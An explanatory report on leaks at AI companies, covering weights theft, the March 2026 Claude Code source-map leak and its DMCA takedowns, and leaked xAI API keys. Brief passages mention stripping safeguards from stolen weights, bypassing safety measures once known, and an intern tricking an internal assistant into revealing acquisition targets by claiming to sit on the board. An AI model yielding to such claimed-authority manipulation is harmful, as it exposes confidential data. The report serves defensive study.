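# Leaked confidential information at AI companies: containment, response and prevention

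## Confidential information at an AI company and the usual response to a leak

A leak is confidential information reaching people not authorised to have it, whether through an accident, a theft or somebody's decision to disclose it. AI companies are unusually exposed to leaks. Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spend very large sums producing trained models, software, experimental results and plans that exist only as files. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company can suffer a serious leak without losing any of its files. How serious a leak is depends on what the files contained and who now has them.

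### What the companies keep secret

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. RAND, a US research institute, describes the theft of weights as direct access to the "crown jewels" of a developer's work, because the weights condense everything the developer spent on data, algorithms and computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) at hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief avoids that expense, and *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run a model, notes that a competitor could adapt a stolen model or sell access to it at almost no extra cost. According to the safety report, those interested in stealing weights range from amateur hackers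 to nation-states. Some of them would want to remove the model's safeguards, which anyone who holds the weights can do.

Source code is the program text behind a company's products and its training systems. Rivals want it for the engineering and for what it reveals about the company's plans. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the leak gave competitors a detailed roadmap of unreleased features and internal data on how the company's models performed.

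Confidential research methods are harder to define. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, list what a developer would want to hide even from an outside evaluator, including the model's architecture (its internal structure), the techniques used in training, and the ways a model uses extra computation while it works on an answer. They cite an estimate that algorithmic progress, to which architecture contributes, halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer two years behind needs eight times the computing power for the same result. This gives rivals a reason to want the methods, and OpenAI left architectural details out of its GPT-4 report because of "the competitive landscape". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, calls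 such knowledge "algorithmic secrets" and says companies probably neglect its security more than that of weights. It is also hard to guard because, unlike an enormous weights file, a good idea may be short enough to pass on in a sentence of conversation.

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a company gives its model before a user's first message. Curious users want to read it, and so do people trying to get around the model's rules. Bucknall and colleagues argue that someone who knows how safety measures work can bypass them more easily, and that a competitor can copy effective ones. They do not discuss prompts specifically, but the same reasoning applies to them.

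Internal documents and messages interest rivals and reporters because they show what a company intends before it announces anything. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that, days before the Claude Code leak, Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public, including a draft blog post about a powerful unreleased model.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that grant access to a system, and attackers steal them for that access. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of an attacker who obtains an administrator's credentials at a software provider, putting its customers' data at risk.

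Customer data differs from a company's other confidential information because it belongs to someone else. Under terms it offers customers, Anthropic treats their content as the customer's confidential information and may share it only with employees, agents and advisers who need to know it and have accepted a duty of confidentiality. Fraudsters and a customer's competitors may want such data. *Anthropic accidentally exposes system behind Claude Code*, by Ghaffary and Anderson, quotes Anthropic's statement that the Claude Code leak involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. The statement distinguished a leak of Anthropic's own property from one that would have put other people at risk.

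### What the owner can still change

After a leak, the practical difference between these things is whether the owner can change each one so that the leaked copy loses its value.

| Information | Can the owner devalue the leaked copy? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Yes | Revoke the key and issue a new one. Anything a thief already took with it stays taken. |
| System prompts | In part | Rewrite the prompt. Readers keep the old text. |
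| Source code | In part | Ship new versions and fix exposed weaknesses. The design and the plans stay readable. |
| Model weights | No | The copy goes on working. |
| Research methods | No | Nobody can unlearn an idea. |
| Internal documents and messages | No | The company can change its plans, but readers still know what it wrote. |
| Customer data | Mostly no | A customer can change a leaked password but not a medical history. |

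Some of the damage that the owner of a stolen model cannot undo fades with time. The safety report estimates that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a stolen model should keep its commercial edge over freely available models for less than a year. Its capacity for harm does not expire in the same way, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so when better models exist.

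*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, suggests that companies could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that they have planted backdoors (hidden weaknesses) in their weights, so that a thief who used them might expose himself. The idea is speculative, and it would do little to deter someone who only wanted to run the model on an isolated machine.

### How information gets out

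In an accidental exposure, someone authorized to handle confidential information puts it where others can access it. In the Claude Code leak, Anthropic included an internal debugging file in a routine update to a public registry where developers download software. People outside the company got the code by downloading the update, without breaking into any system.

An outside thief has to get past the company's defences. The safety report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although intruders had got into Microsoft's email systems. The absence of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, and the victim may not notice or may keep quiet.

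Insiders (employees, contractors or programs with legitimate access) need far fewer steps than outsiders to reach confidential information. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on tampering with AI models, notes that they already have valid credentials and know the systems. Its examples include the US Justice Department's charges against a Google employee accused of stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. Insiders may also have reasons other than money. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a researcher who travels to a hostile country, where officials press him for research ideas before letting him leave, and staff who might release weights because they believe everyone should have them.

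Deliberate disclosure in the public interest can look the same in the access logs as any other leak. A whistleblower is a person who reports suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside or outside the organisation, and the case for protecting whistleblowers starts from the fact that companies keep secrets for more than one purpose. Companies mostly rely on trade secret law, which covers information that has economic value from being secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to protect. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concedes that this may be the only reasonable way to protect source code, but calls it "a poor way to protect the public interest", because outsiders cannot check a secret program unless somebody discloses something about it. Bucknall and colleagues add that a developer might have an incentive to keep its training data private as a defence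 against copyright claims, or to obscure which version of a model an evaluator tested.

The argument against such disclosures is that one employee may be wrong about what the public needs to know, and leaked weights or customer data cannot be retrieved. Sending a regulator a memo about a safety failure carries far less of that risk than posting a model online. Motive alone is therefore a weak basis for judging a leak, and a company can in good faith call an act theft while its former employee, also in good faith, calls it a warning.

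The number of people who receive the information matters as much as how it leaked. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that publicly releasing model weights that can help build weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than a rival superpower stealing them, because a public release also reaches terrorists. Information also stops being a trade secret once it is publicly known or easy to find out.

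### The NIST response cycle

Incident response is the organised work of detecting, limiting, investigating and recovering from a security incident. NIST's definition of an incident covers anything that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information without lawful authority, and any violation of security policy. This includes a careless upload or a leak by a disloyal employee, though every example of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give begins with an attacker.

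The familiar incident response cycle comes from the 2012 edition of NIST's guidance. It has four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity, which feeds lessons back into preparation. Nelson and colleagues replaced that cycle in April 2025. They explain that in 2012 incidents were fairly rare and narrow, and a separate team could usually deal with one in a day or two, but incidents are now frequent and recovery often takes weeks or months. Their new model has six "Functions". Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, and staff are to pass on lessons as soon as they learn them. Under the guidance, organisations may use whichever model suits them, and the older terms still make it easier to follow what responders do.

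To prepare, the company decides who has authority to shut a system down, writes procedures for the most likely incidents and rehearses them. It also keeps an inventory of its data, with owners and locations, so that responders can tell what an intruder might have reached. To detect incidents, it watches networks, email, file-sharing services and staff activity for anything odd, then decides whether what it finds meets the criteria for an incident. Nelson and colleagues warn that working out how large an incident is is often one of the hardest parts, and that a superficial search can let it continue unnoticed on other machines.

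Containment means "preventing the expansion of an incident". During eradication, responders delete malicious software, disable breached accounts and fix the weaknesses that the attacker exploited. During recovery, they restore systems from clean backups, change passwords and check that everything works. If the intruder was very sophisticated, they may also have to replace the hardware. The lessons go into a report on what happened, what the responders did and what the company should change.

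### Containment inside and outside the company's systems

When an attacker infects a laptop, responders can move it to an isolated network, quarantine the malicious software and cut off the user's account. They may also delay containment and steer the attacker into a monitored decoy system to gather evidence, although Nelson and colleagues caution that the delay gives the attacker time to break into other systems. These measures work because the company controls the machine, the network and the account.

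If the attacker has already copied a folder from the laptop, isolating the machine stops more files from leaving but does not affect that copy, which is on equipment the company does not own. Containment then has a looser meaning, which is action that stops a leak from spreading further or limits what holders of the information can do with it. The company can contain the leak of a key on its own by revoking the key, but to stop a document from spreading it needs other people's cooperation or a legal claim on them. In the United States the usual tool is a takedown notice, a request under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) that a host remove infringing material.

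The best indication of how much removal can achieve comes from models whose developers released the weights on purpose. The safety report finds that when GitHub or Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, take down a model, they create a significant barrier for many casual misusers. Motivated people can still get the model if anyone has saved a copy or posted it elsewhere. The same is true of a leaked file, which people can copy repeatedly before a host acts on the first removal request. Backups, which NIST recommends for incidents that damage the integrity or availability of data, cannot make a secret confidential again either.

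Little guidance on responding to leaks is specific to AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists how to limit the spread of algorithmic secrets after their release as a question that still needs research. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, whose rankings put response frameworks and playbooks for AI incidents third among the most cost-effective things the field could work on. As of July 2026, then, these still needed to be built. A company whose weights or methods leak can work from the general response cycle, but its plan will fail early if it assumes the company can recover every copy.

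Much of the effort to prevent leaks goes into limiting who holds a secret. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that access to model weights should last only as long as it is needed. A compartment is a project whose details only named staff may see or discuss.

An internal AI tool can accidentally give employees confidential information they aren't meant to see. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (2025), by researchers at Google, gives the example of a trading firm that keeps its teams' code separate but then trains one code-completion model on all of it. Any employee might then be able to prompt the model to reproduce another team's code. *Hasty Adoption of Internal AI Tools Can Expose Sensitive Data* (Norris, Rosenthal-Larrea and Nickles, 2026) describes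 a hypothetical intern who gets a list of acquisition targets from the company's new assistant by telling it he sits on the board. The paper recommends giving employees no more access through the tool than they already have to the data behind it. It also recommends checking that data for secrets before training, because a model is difficult to "untrain".

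## Claude Code's source code, March 2026

The Claude Code leak is a good test of how far a company can contain source code once it is public, because Anthropic had several advantages. It knew within a day what it had released, it controlled the package that contained the code, and the best-known copies were on one website with an established removal procedure. Anthropic still could not get the code back, and its attempt to do so disabled many unrelated repositories.

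### The release and the first day

Early on Tuesday 31 March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm, the public registry for JavaScript software. The package contained a 59.8 MB source map. Before release, developers usually convert programs into a compact form that computers can run but people can hardly read. A source map links this form back to the original files to help engineers trace faults, and it often includes the full original text. Anyone with the map could therefore rebuild Anthropic's source code, which The Hacker News (2026) put at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines of TypeScript, a language closely related to JavaScript. Axios reported that the map also pointed to a zip archive of the code on Anthropic's own cloud storage, so some people may not have needed to rebuild it.

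Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, spotted the file the same day and posted about it on X, where it drew millions of views. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that within hours people had copied the complete code to several GitHub repositories. Anthropic withdrew the package, and its next release was 2.1.89. Anthropic said in a statement that no customer data or credentials had been exposed, and called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach".

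Withdrawing the package was containment in the strict sense because it stopped further downloads from npm, but it did not affect copies that people had already installed.

The leaked files made up a harness, the software that connects an AI model to the user, data and other programs. *Anthropic Code Crisis Creates Copyright Contradiction* (Ball, 2026) argues that, apart from weights and user data, this was among the most sensitive material Anthropic could have released, because rivals could compare it with their own code and narrow the gap in coding performance. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that outsiders had already reverse engineered parts of the program, but that the leak gave the first clear view of how Claude Code assembles the context it gives the model, and of the loop in which the model chooses an action, reads the result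 and chooses again.

### One notice and 8,100 repositories

Late on Tuesday, Anthropic sent GitHub a takedown notice for a repository (a project's files and their history) where a user called nirholas had posted the leaked code. The notice also listed the addresses of 96 forks, which are copies of a repository under other accounts on the same site. GitHub links each fork to its parent and treats the linked group as a network. By Wednesday, it had disabled about 8,100 repositories, more than 80 times as many as Anthropic had listed.

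GitHub disabled the extra repositories under a rule about large networks. Until 2014, it automatically disabled every fork of a repository it disabled. GitHub ended that practice in *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) because a fork may differ a lot from its parent, and told copyright owners to investigate and report each fork themselves. That is still the default in GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, with two exceptions. When people are actively forking a repository and the owner has identified every existing fork, GitHub will also disable new forks that appear before it processes the notice. When a network has more than 100 repositories, GitHub may disable all of it if the owner has reviewed a representative number of forks and swears that all or most of the forks infringe to the same extent as the parent.

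Anthropic made the statement about large networks. Ars Technica's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* quotes a note in which GitHub explained that it had acted because the sender alleged that "all or most of the forks were infringing to the same extent". Little else in the procedure could have caught a mistake. GitHub does not investigate forks itself. It gives users about one business day to remove the offending material if an owner objects to only part of a repository, but skips this waiting period if the owner claims that the whole repository infringes, as Anthropic's lawyers had.

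Many of the disabled repositories were forks of Anthropic's public Claude Code repository, which it maintains so that outsiders can report bugs and suggest fixes. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, identified some of the people affected. Danila Poyarkov had simply forked the public repository. Daniel San's fork contained only skills (reusable instructions for the tool), examples and documentation. A developer known as Theo had forked the public repository to propose an edit to one skill. The repository with the leaked code must have been linked to Anthropic's public one for a rule about networks to affect these people. Presumably nirholas had created it as a fork.

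Checking a small random sample of forks would probably have revealed the problem. If, say, only 10% of the forks in the network did not contain the leak, a lawyer who opened 30 at random would have had about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9^30) of finding at least one that did not belong in the notice. Checking only forks of the nirholas repository would have missed the problem, because those were the most likely to contain the leak.

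Anthropic quickly asked GitHub to restrict the takedown to the one repository and 96 forks, which PCMag's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* describes as a partial retraction. Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks* reports that Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, wrote that the wider takedown was "not intentional", and that a colleague, Thariq Shihipar, blamed "a communication mistake". Without the retraction, each innocent developer would have had to file a counter notice and then wait 10 to 14 days for GitHub to restore the repository, or longer if Anthropic sued. But the narrower request didn't cover any unlisted fork that did contain the leaked code.

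Gergely Orosz, who writes a technology newsletter, called the episode DMCA abuse and argued that it is illegal to file a takedown against something that infringes no copyright. A valid notice does need an infringement, but US law makes the sender liable for knowingly misrepresenting one, and a mistake that Anthropic reversed almost at once would be weak evidence that it did so knowingly. The stronger criticism is that Anthropic had reason to know what the sworn statement would do, because it had made the same allegation in a notice on 10 March 2025, and GitHub (2025) had acted against an entire network of 438 repositories.

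Several reports mistook the 8,100 disabled repositories for 8,100 notices. Jenkins does so in her title and near the start of her article, although she later describes one request that disabled 8,100 repositories. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* repeated the figure and credited it to the blog that published her piece. The headline of GigaLaw's *Anthropic Sends Thousands of Takedown Notices for Claude Code* makes the same error, although the text describes a single request. GitHub's annual figures rule out 8,100 notices. According to TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims*, the site processed 2,661 notices in all of 2025, so Anthropic would have had to send three years' worth in a day. The error matters because 8,100 notices would have meant 8,100 separate decisions about infringement, and Anthropic had listed only 97 addresses.

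The network rule also distorts GitHub's statistics. Notices in 2025 affected 47,228 repositories, 51.6% more than the year before, or about 18 per notice, but few notices are close to that average. August and November accounted for nearly half the year's total, which TorrentFreak attributes to a few bulk complaints about projects with many forks. The number of projects taken down also rose from 6,358 in the second half of 2023 to 18,472 in the first half of 2024, and GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of that increase to a single takedown. An increase in these figures is therefore poor evidence that more developers are infringing copyright.

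### Copying against removal

Speed matters because copies can multiply quickly. Nobody has published a measured copying rate for the leak, but if the number of copies doubled every 30 minutes, one copy would become 4,096 in six hours (12 doublings).

Now suppose that somebody is removing copies at the same time. Doubling every 30 minutes means that each copy produces a new one about every 43 minutes on average (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693). The total shrinks only if the average copy is removed sooner than that, before it has replaced itself. Epidemiologists use the same reasoning when they ask whether each infected person infects more than one other. If the average copy lasts an hour, it produces about 1.4 new ones, so the total still grows, but it doubles roughly every 108 minutes instead of every 30.

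No ordinary takedown procedure works within 43 minutes, because somebody has to find the copy, check it and write the notice, and then the host has to process it. Anthropic released the package early on Tuesday, and GitHub received the notice late that day. A rule that lets GitHub disable a whole network at once is an understandable response, but it saves time by not examining each repository.

Even a very thorough removal leaves some copies behind. If all 8,100 repositories had contained the leaked code, removing 99% of them would have left 81. At the original rate of doubling, those would have grown back to 8,100 in about three hours and twenty minutes.

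The number of copies cannot keep doubling at this rate, which would turn one copy into 281 trillion within a day. Copying slows once most of the people who want the code have it, and removals then have a more lasting effect. A takedown on the second day may therefore limit the number of public copies more than the first calculation suggests, but only because most of the interested people already have the code.

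Besides making public forks, people had installed the package from npm, downloaded archives and copied repositories to their own computers. A notice to GitHub does not affect those copies, and anyone who has one can upload the code again. *Anthropic Leaked Its Own Source Code and May Not Own It*, a personal blog post on wshoffner.dev, reports that some people had also archived the code on decentralised platforms that do not respond to takedown notices.

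The number of copies is uncertain. The Ars Technica report quoted in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Entire Claude Code CLI Source Code* (2026) put the number of forks in the tens of thousands, and the blog post gives 41,500. GitHub's figure of 8,100 is more reliable as a count of repositories, but it includes legitimate repositories.

### The Python rewrite

Before GitHub acted, Sigrid Jin, a Korean programmer who expected Anthropic to respond with takedowns, had already produced a version that was not a straight copy. Jin worked through the early hours with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in a different programming language, Python, and published the result on GitHub as claw-code. Jenkins reports that it collected 100,000 bookmarks and became the fastest-growing repository in the site's history. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and another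 competitor of Anthropic, gave Jin credit to use its Grok models, which Jin said "greatly helped" with the rewrite.

Claw-code was still online at the end of April. Anthropic's takedown covered direct copies, but it is much less clear whether copyright applies to a rewrite. Ball explains that copyright protects code as written, so studying a program and then writing something similar is generally lawful. To protect what the program does, the owner needs a patent, which takes far longer to get. On this view, copyright never protected most of what rivals could learn from the leak.

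Jenkins is more doubtful about claw-code. A copyright owner also controls derivative works, including translations, and rewriting a program piece by piece in another language may be closer to translating a novel than to writing a new one on the same theme. Software companies have traditionally avoided that accusation with a clean room, in which one group describes what the original does and a separate group writes new code from the description alone. Jenkins notes that nobody has yet applied this idea to AI in court. It is also unclear what the separation would mean when one person directs an AI tool through the whole job. Claw-code's maintainers acknowledge the leak as part of the project's background and say that independent audits found no proprietary Anthropic code in the project. Jenkins considers the matter legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

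A court that found copying would still have to consider fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Claw-code's defenders could cite *Sega* and *Sony*, in which courts allowed companies to copy code while working out how to make compatible products, and *Google v. Oracle*, in which the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse the interface through which programmers called another company's software. Anthropic could answer that claw-code substitutes for a product Anthropic sells by subscription, a market harm that weighs against fair use.

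Anthropic might also have trouble showing that it owns copyright in all of the original code. Jenkins cites reports that Claude Code wrote around 90% of its own code, and US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a computer scientist tried to register a work that listed an AI system as its author. He lost, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. The case does not settle whether copyright protects code when an engineer plans the program, instructs the tool, rejects some of its output and edits the rest. Ball expects *Allen v. Perlmutter*, about an image that a user generated with hundreds of prompts, to give courts a chance to decide how much human direction is enough.

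A court could conclude very little from the percentage alone. Even if Claude generated 90% of the lines, human engineers could have chosen the program's structure and revised the code, and the lines they wrote themselves would still be protected. Jin's ownership of the rewrite is also uncertain, because Codex wrote much of it. GitHub checks that a notice meets the legal requirements before acting on it, but leaves the two sides to argue about ownership.

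Critics also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. When authors sued it for using their books, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, its lawyers argued that downloading pirated copies should not matter if the eventual use was transformative, meaning it turned the books into something new. The judge rejected that argument, and Anthropic agreed to a settlement expected to cost about $1.5 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. Ball, who disclosed that two of his books are covered by the settlement, does not think it hypocritical to bring one copyright claim while defending against another. But he thinks Anthropic has ended up close to the opposite of its earlier position, and that this would become more awkward if it sued a company for improving its products with the leaked code. The defendant in such a case might well quote Anthropic's arguments from *Bartz*.

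### Malware aimed at people looking for the code

On 1 April PiunikaWeb reported that suspicious npm packages were appearing, apparently aimed at developers who were trying to compile the leaked code. To compile it, a developer has to install the packages it depends on. The leaked files listed these dependencies, and a company's private code often refers to internal packages that do not exist on the public npm registry. An attacker can register one of the missing names there. When a developer installs the dependencies, npm then fetches the attacker's package, which can run commands on the developer's computer during installation.

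The attack needs no flaw in Claude Code. A leak makes it unusually easy because people are in a hurry and have no official copy to check a download against. Removing the best-known repositories may temporarily increase the risk, because people still looking for the code turn to less familiar sources. A company can reduce the risk by registering its internal package names before an attacker does and by warning users publicly. Anthropic's assurance about customer data accurately described the leaked files, but customers who went looking for those files could still be harmed.

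### What removal still achieves

Takedowns can help a company even when they cannot remove every copy. PiunikaWeb found that direct copies of the code were harder to find after GitHub acted. But this mainly hinders casual users, as the *International AI Safety Report* found with AI models, and Anthropic had more reason to worry about more determined people.

The commercial argument is stronger. A business that builds its product from someone else's code needs to sell it openly, and customers and investors may ask where the code came from. Anthropic's notice showed the industry that it objected to copying. That would make it harder for a defendant to claim ignorance, and US courts can award more for deliberate infringement, up to $150,000 for a single work. Anthropic did not need the notice to keep its right to sue, because copyright does not lapse when an owner ignores some infringers. Trying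 promptly to remove the code could also help Anthropic argue under trade-secret law that it took reasonable measures to protect it.

A notice against only the named copies would have secured most of these advantages. Businesses are deterred by their risk of being sued, which does not change much when GitHub disables another 8,000 repositories. The extra removals did harm Anthropic, because some of the forks belonged to developers who used its product or were trying to improve it.

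Two cases from November 2026 show when removal is more likely to work. Van der Sar's *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* describes a notice about a tool that unlocked paid features in Wand, an app that modifies video games. The notice identified four files but included the statement about large networks, and GitHub processed it against about 102,000 repositories, more than twice the total for all of 2025. The tool's developer deleted the four files and announced on 20 November that he would stop maintaining the project. The rights holder got much of what it wanted, although the main repository stayed online.

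The outcome was different for Movix, a French pirate streaming site whose operators had shared its source code openly. *Pirate Site Movix's Source Code Survives Four Rounds of GitHub Takedowns* (Van der Sar) reports that a French rightsholder group repeatedly had copies removed, including another 38 forks with the support of a court order, but a new copy was still online and receiving updates.

Wand-Enhancer needed a maintainer, because a tool that modifies another program can stop working whenever that program changes. Persuading its developer to quit therefore does the tool lasting damage. Leaked source code, however, remains informative without maintenance. An engineer at a rival company who read Anthropic's files on the first day could use what he learned without publishing any of the code, and Anthropic would probably never know.

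Takedowns also rely on the host's willingness to act quickly. GitHub has a strong incentive to do so, because US law protects it from liability for its users' infringements if it follows the notice procedure. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Cox v. Sony* that service providers "are not automatically liable" for infringement by users, in the words of GitHub's *Developer policy update*. TorrentFreak expects the ruling to give GitHub somewhat more room to side with developers, without fundamentally changing its policy. Hosts may become less willing to act on weak or overbroad notices.

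### The earlier exposure and the missing release check

Anthropic had made a similar mistake a year before. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Code's source was exposed in February 2025, and PiunikaWeb describes a smaller leak that year to which Anthropic also responded aggressively. The notice of 10 March 2025 that covered 438 repositories appears to be part of that response. Anthropic sent a second notice with the same date, revised after GitHub asked for changes, that identified every known fork. GitHub (2025) then acted against a network of 15 repositories under its rule for repositories that people are actively forking. Identifying each fork took more preparation than making a general statement about a large network.

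A small packaging mistake caused the 2026 leak. Developers can give npm a file called .npmignore, which lists what to leave out of a package. Trend Micro, a security company, found that Anthropic's list did not exclude source maps, which Bun, the tool used to build Claude Code, creates by default, so they were published with the package. Cherny said that releasing the software involved a few manual steps and that the team had done one of them incorrectly. He blamed the process rather than any one person, and said the team had made improvements and was adding more automated checks.

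The safest change is to list the files a package should contain instead of the files to leave out. npm supports this and then excludes nearly everything else. If somebody forgets an entry, the program may fail a test because a necessary file is missing, but the company's source code stays private.

A second safeguard is an automatic check that opens the exact package customers would receive and blocks publication if it contains a source map. The check has to search the contents of files as well as their names, because a source map can be embedded in the program itself, where a rule excluding files ending in .map would miss it. Because the check examines the finished package, it works whether the source map got in through a build setting, an incomplete list or a forgotten manual step. It would have stopped the release of version 2.1.88, and the February 2025 exposure too if that also involved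 a source map. Either Anthropic had no such check after the first leak, or the check did not cover the way it released version 2.1.88.

A limit on package size would have been a cruder safeguard. An automated check could easily have detected an unexpected file of nearly 60 MB, and an engineer could have held the release until somebody explained it. But such limits produce false alarms when a product grows for legitimate reasons, and a team that releases updates often will be tempted to ignore them. Refusing to publish source maps avoids this problem for a closed-source product, because customers do not need them to run it.

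The zip archive on Anthropic's cloud storage needed separate protection. If the storage had required an employee's login, outsiders could not have used the address in the source map to download the archive. They might still have rebuilt the code from the map itself, so the login would have helped only if combined with a check on the package.

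## Leaked access keys at xAI, 2025

Anthropic needed GitHub's help to take down its source code and still could not remove every copy. A leaked key should be much easier to contain, because the company that issued it can revoke it. In 2025, keys to the private models of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, appeared on GitHub twice. The first kept working for about two months after an automated warning. The second still worked after the person who posted it took the file down.

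### The first key, March to May

Programs use xAI's models through an application programming interface (API). With each request, a program sends an API key, a string of characters that identifies the developer. Someone who steals a key can send requests to the models as that developer but does not get the models' weights, because the models run on xAI's servers.

By 2 March 2025, a member of xAI's technical staff had uploaded such a key to a public GitHub repository. The key was in a .env file, which holds a program's settings and is often uploaded by accident with the rest of the code. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, also scans public repositories and emails developers for free when it finds a leak. It automatically emailed the employee that day. GitGuardian admits that the alert was one of hundreds and that it didn't investigate further at the time, although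 the employee's address ended in x.ai.

About two months later, Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys independently found the key and posted about it on LinkedIn. GitGuardian then confirmed that it still worked. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported that the key gave access to at least 60 private or fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular purpose). One was called "tweet-rejector" and another "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier thought that xAI had trained some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla.

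GitGuardian spent several hours looking for someone at xAI to tell about the leaked key. Many companies publish a security.txt file, a standard way of listing a security contact on a website, but xAI had none, and the one for its sister company X had expired in January 2024. GitGuardian eventually wrote to a general safety address at 11 a.m. on 30 April. Twelve hours later, xAI asked it to resubmit the report through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who find security flaws. A few hours after that, the repository disappeared and the key stopped working, but nobody told GitGuardian. The key had been public for about 60 days.

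In xAI's defence, it revoked the key within a day of the first report to the company itself. Most of the delay came earlier, when the only warning went to one employee, who either missed it or did not act on it. GitGuardian could have shortened the delay by alerting xAI as well. GitGuardian's complaint about HackerOne is still reasonable, because a reward programme helps a company sort real flaws from mistaken reports, whereas staff can check whether a leaked key works by trying it.

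Neither KrebsOnSecurity nor GitGuardian reported that anyone had misused the key, though neither could see xAI's logs. Caturegli saw no sign that the key exposed government or user data, but warned that the private models might reveal details of internal projects, much as the trading firm's code-completion model might. Carole Winqwist, GitGuardian's marketing chief, suggested that an attacker might also alter a model or plant malicious code, but the published findings show only that the key let people query the models.

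### The second key, July

On 13 July 2025, Marko Elez uploaded a script called agent.py, which contained an xAI access key, to GitHub. Elez was a 25-year-old employee of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the US government's cost-cutting body, and had previously worked for several of Musk's companies. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that the key gave access to at least 52 models, including a version of Grok 4 that xAI had created four days earlier.

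GitGuardian flagged the key and Caturegli emailed Elez. The repository soon disappeared, apparently because Elez acted on the warning, but the key still worked when KrebsOnSecurity published its report the next day. Anyone who had copied the script before the repository disappeared could still use the key.

The July article describes the person behind the first leak as another DOGE employee. The May article calls him a member of xAI's staff and does not say that he worked for DOGE. Both could be true, since people moved between Musk's companies and DOGE, but the x.ai email address supports the May article's description.

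### Revoke, check the logs, then delete

A company that leaks a key should first revoke it, then check its access logs for any use of the key while it was public, and remove the public copy last. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists revoking the key or rotating it (replacing it with a new one) as the first step, and says this may be enough to solve the problem.

Deleting the file does not remove the key from the project's history. Git, the system that GitHub is built on, keeps every saved version of a project, so anyone can still open a version that contains the file. GitHub says the file may also survive in places such as forks, cached pages on its own site and copies that people have downloaded. Deleting the whole repository does not remove the downloaded copies. GitGuardian also points out that GitHub has a public feed of every new change and that people watch it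 for keys, so a thief may have a copy before the developer notices the mistake.

A company can rewrite a repository's history to remove the key, but a colleague who still has the old version can put it back by accident. Anyone with an older copy can also find the key by comparing the two histories. Fast removal matters more when the company cannot be sure that revocation worked. GitGuardian's *How to remediate sensitive data leaks* gives the example of a password that people may have reused on many systems.

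The attack on LiteLLM, a widely used tool for connecting programs to AI models, shows what can happen when a company only deletes the file. In *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, Martin (2026) reports that the company accidentally published a master key in May 2026, noticed, and removed the file without revoking the key. In October an attacker used the key to take control of LiteLLM's repositories and release a version of the tool that stole users' credentials. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times in the roughly two hours it was available.

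In some of its advice, GitGuardian tells teams to work out what a key unlocks, check the logs and find out what will break before they rotate it, because revoking a key that a live service depends on can turn a small incident into an outage. If the key leaked only inside the company, an outage may do more harm than the leak. The risk of an outage is a weaker reason to wait when strangers can already copy the key. Revoking the key does not erase the logs, so the company can still investigate afterwards. According to the documentation page *Security*, xAI's customers can disable a key temporarily as well as delete it, so a team can switch off a leaked key at once and turn it back on for a few minutes if something essential fails.

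Investigators may not be able to answer every question from the logs. An intruder's requests appear under the name of the employee whose key was used, so investigators have to look for unusual hours, unfamiliar network addresses or models that the employee never used. xAI also deletes the text of customers' requests and the models' answers after 30 days. If the same rule covered staff accounts in 2025, then by the time xAI revoked the first key, it could no longer read requests from the first half of the exposure.

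### How common leaked keys are

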